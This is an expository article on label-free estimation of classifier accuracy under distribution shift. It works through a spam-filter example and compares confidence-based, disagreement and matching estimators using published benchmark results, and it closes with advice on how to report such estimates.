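Average confidence gives the covariate-shift answer if the filter's confidence matches its old accuracy on each kind of email. Calibration on the old server doesn't guarantee this. For example, a filter that is right 80% of the time on the old server and reports 80% for every email is calibrated there, but its average confidence is 80% on any server. A common variant adds the change in average confidence to the accuracy on the old server. It is correct if the filter is overconfident by the same amount on both servers.

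Average confidence tends to be too optimistic on shifted data. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, explain that it measures the distance between the classifier's probabilities and its own predicted classes, and that no other labels would be closer. They instead assign labels to the target inputs in the source proportions, choosing the assignment that best fits the probabilities. On the mail server, this means labelling half of the email "ordinary". Only 16% has no link, so another 34% must come from emails with links. The estimated error is 0.16 × 0.125 + 0.34 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 40%. Even if half of the email really is still spam, the filter's accuracy could be anywhere from 34% to 66%, so unchanged class frequencies don't guarantee that the estimated accuracy of 60% is right.

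Disagreement methods train the same kind of classifier twice, with different random choices, and estimate its error as the rate at which the two runs disagree. According to Garg and colleagues, Jiang and others showed in 2021 that this works, on average over training runs, if the runs are calibrated as a group. Take emails that 90% of runs classify as spam. Two random runs disagree on such an email with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If 90% of these emails are spam, as calibration requires, a random run is also wrong 18% of the time. But if only 60% are spam on the new server, a random run is wrong 42% of the time, while the disagreement rate stays at 18%. Calibration is a different assumption from the independent errors that make it possible to work out three filters' accuracies, but runs that share every mistake violate both.

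Regression relies on past trends. Suppose a provider has plotted the link filter's accuracy against the share of emails with links on earlier servers. For every 10-point rise in that share, accuracy fell by 1.25 points if covariate shift held on all the servers, or rose by 3.3 points if label shift did. A line fitted under either type of shift matches those servers perfectly but predicts the wrong direction of change for servers under the other type.

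### When a confidence threshold works

Average thresholded confidence in effect counts predictions above its confidence cut-off as right and the rest as wrong. The method sets the cut-off so that, on the source data, wrong predictions counted as right are as common as right predictions counted as wrong. Its accuracy estimate for the target data is correct exactly when these two mistakes are equally common there too.

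On the old mail server, the method has to count 80% of emails as right. It counts the 40% without links, where confidence is higher, and two thirds of those with links, which we can pick at random because their confidence is the same. It then counts 15% of emails as right when the filter is wrong and another 15% as wrong when the filter is right, so the mistakes cancel. Of the new emails, 16% have no links, so the same rule counts 0.16 + 0.84 × 2/3 = 72% as right. Under covariate shift, it counts 16% of emails as right when the filter is wrong and 21% as wrong when the filter is right, so the estimate is five points too low.

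Garg and colleagues describe a simple model in which the balance holds after a shift. Each input has an invariant feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature, which is +1 or −1. For example, the invariant feature could be spread evenly from 1 to 9 in the first class and from −9 to −1 in the second, and the two features could have the same sign 80% of the time in the source. A classifier adds the invariant feature to three times the spurious one and predicts the first class if the total is positive. Its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero.

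When the signs match, the classifier is always right, and the total is at least 4 away from zero. When they don't match, an input from the first class has a total equal to its invariant feature minus 3, so the classifier is wrong if that feature is below 3. (The other class is a mirror image.) This happens for a quarter of the mismatched inputs, or 5% of the source. To count 5% as wrong, the method sets its cut-off at a distance of 1 from zero, so it counts the mismatched inputs with an invariant feature between 2 and 4. It misses the errors between 1 and 2, but counts an equal number of correct predictions between 3 and 4 as wrong.

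If the share of mismatched inputs rises from 20% to 60%, the true error triples to 15%, and so does the estimated error, because both come entirely from mismatched inputs. Garg and colleagues prove that the estimated accuracy converges to the true accuracy for any share of mismatched inputs in the target, as long as the classifier gives the invariant feature a positive weight. With 10,000 source examples, 20% of them mismatched, their bound guarantees with 95% probability that the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the true accuracy.

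Thresholded confidence can overestimate accuracy if the invariant feature has a narrower range in the target. In this example, the estimate stays accurate while the upper end is at 4 or above, because the inputs between 3 and 4 offset the missed errors. If the range shrinks to between 1 and 3, the classifier is wrong about every mismatched input, but the method counts only half of them as wrong. With 60% mismatched, it reports an accuracy of 70% when the true figure is 40%. The method fails here even though the accuracy is identifiable. Covariate shift and overlap both hold, so importance weighting would give the right answer with enough data.

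### The 2022 results

Garg and colleagues tested their method on many image and text datasets. The table gives some of the average errors, in percentage points, for models calibrated on source data.

| Target | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
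| Nonliving-26, same subpopulations | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Nonliving-26 sorts photographs of objects into 26 broad classes, each made up of several narrower types. In the last row, the target contains only types that were absent from training, as if a classifier had learned "dog" from retrievers and was then tested on huskies. People would still agree on the labels, but overlap fails, and the source data doesn't show how the classifier classifies the new types.

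An average can also hide much larger estimation errors. In some of Lu and colleagues' tests on Nonliving-26, thresholded confidence predicted that the classifier's error was about 10% when it was close to 100%. A thresholded version of their matching method reduced the average estimation error on new subpopulations from 16.6 to 10.5 points. But the method's assumption failed on a collection of online comments where class frequencies had shifted. There it overestimated the classifier's error and was off by 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for average confidence.

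Garg and colleagues also tested regression by fitting a line relating confidence to accuracy on shifts with familiar subpopulations, then applying it to shifts with new ones. This cut the average estimation error on Nonliving-26 from 29.9 to 18.1 points, which is slightly better than the version of thresholded confidence in that comparison (19.4) but still too large for most decisions. On the other three datasets of this kind, thresholded confidence did better without any labelled target data.

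### Where estimators stand in 2026

Newer methods have lower average errors but still depend on the kind of shift. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each predicted class and combines several estimates. The average error over three image tasks was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Two of the tasks used only synthetic corruptions. The third used seven collections of skin-lesion images from institutions that supplied none of the training data, and its average error was 3.9 points. In another test, the target contained only the two classes rarest in training. Adjusting confidence by class reduced the average error there from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still large.

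Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, blend the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, an outside model trained on a large and varied collection of images with text, and use the result in place of labels. Their method's average error over 18 settings was 6.5 points, the lowest of those compared, but it was the best in only six settings. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised the average error to only 8.1 points, still slightly below the figure of about 8.5 for thresholded confidence. Much of the method's success therefore seems to come from setting a threshold on source data, a technique they took from Garg and colleagues.

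The rankings also change from study to study. On a natural shift of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, thresholded confidence had an error of 2.9 points in the 2022 tests and 12.7 in the 2026 tests. On handwritten digits, the error of average confidence fell from 14.8 points to 2.0, almost the best result there. The 2026 tests included models from different stages of training, which may explain part of the difference. A good record with one set of models doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

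The clearest evidence that the assumption matters comes from *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which uses a model that predicts which customers of a music service will fail to renew. Recorded listening can drop because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a software fault loses their records, which doesn't. Importance weighting assumes that customers are listening less, while a matching method that pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old labels assumes that records were lost. The paper simulates both causes and measures the error in the estimated F1 score, which combines the share of flagged customers who leave with the share of leavers who were flagged.

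| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the listening records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method gave excellent estimates in its own case, but in the other case its estimates were worse than the old score. When both changes happened together, the old score was more accurate than either method's estimate.

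Leest and colleagues then used records of the software faults to reproduce them on old labelled data, and weighted that data to reflect the change in customers. This generally reduced the error, though in the experiments they specified which faults had occurred. In a twelve-week illustration, the method still missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled from the week before for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

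*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about an estimator that uses the class frequencies from training. Most of the estimator's errors were below 10 points, and it was less sensitive to a growing gap between predicted and true class frequencies than an estimator based on average confidence. Like Lu and colleagues' method, it should do worse if the true frequencies move away from those in training.

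### What a good record supports

Small errors on past shifts are evidence that an estimator's errors will be small on further shifts of the same kind. Suppose a mail provider has tried an estimator on 19 earlier servers and later obtained labels for all of them. If the new server is like another random draw from the same group, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has only a 5% chance of being the largest. If the worst error so far was 6 points, the provider can give the new estimate a margin of 6 points with 95% confidence. The average of the past errors would not support a margin at that confidence level.

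A clinic that wanted to use the skin-lesion results would have only seven earlier cases. Even if the clinic resembled those institutions in every relevant way, its error would have a one-in-eight chance of being larger than all seven earlier errors. The 95 corrupted copies of one photograph collection don't count as 95 separate cases, because they share the same photographs and the same few types of corruption.

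### How to report a label-free figure

For the link filter, a useful report could be as short as this:

> We estimate that the filter is 77% accurate on the new server. This assumes that the proportion of spam among emails with links, and among emails without links, is the same as on the old server. On 19 earlier servers, estimates made this way were within 6 points of the truth. If instead the overall proportion of spam has changed, but spammers and other senders use links as often as before, the accuracy is 88%. We labelled 125 new emails chosen at random, and the filter was right on 97 of them (78%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 85%).

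The second sentence states an assumption about the new server that a reader could dispute. Saying "The model is well calibrated" wouldn't be enough without specifying where it is calibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which is about monitoring risk decisions before their outcomes are known, accepts confidence as an indicator of reliability only on the assumption that p(y|x) hasn't changed.

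Past shifts, as here, or knowledge of how the data arose can support the assumption. For example, Leest and colleagues' fault records help show whether customers or software changed. The rival figure should come from the most plausible alternative, and calculating it from the same data takes almost no extra work. If there is no single alternative, a range based on a stated limit can replace the rival figure.

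The labelled check matters most, and its result should come first if the check is large enough to be precise. If nobody has labelled any target inputs, the report should say so.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend a small labelled sample when the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed. They also suggest manual review or more labelling when the estimated performance falls below the level the application needs, when different confidence scores give very different estimates, or when the estimated class frequencies move far from those in the validation data. These triggers are sensible, but all three depend only on the model's outputs for unlabelled inputs. Like drift detectors, they can't detect a change in the correct labels if the distribution of inputs stays the same. The provider therefore needs to label some emails on a regular schedule, even when nothing looks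 wrong.
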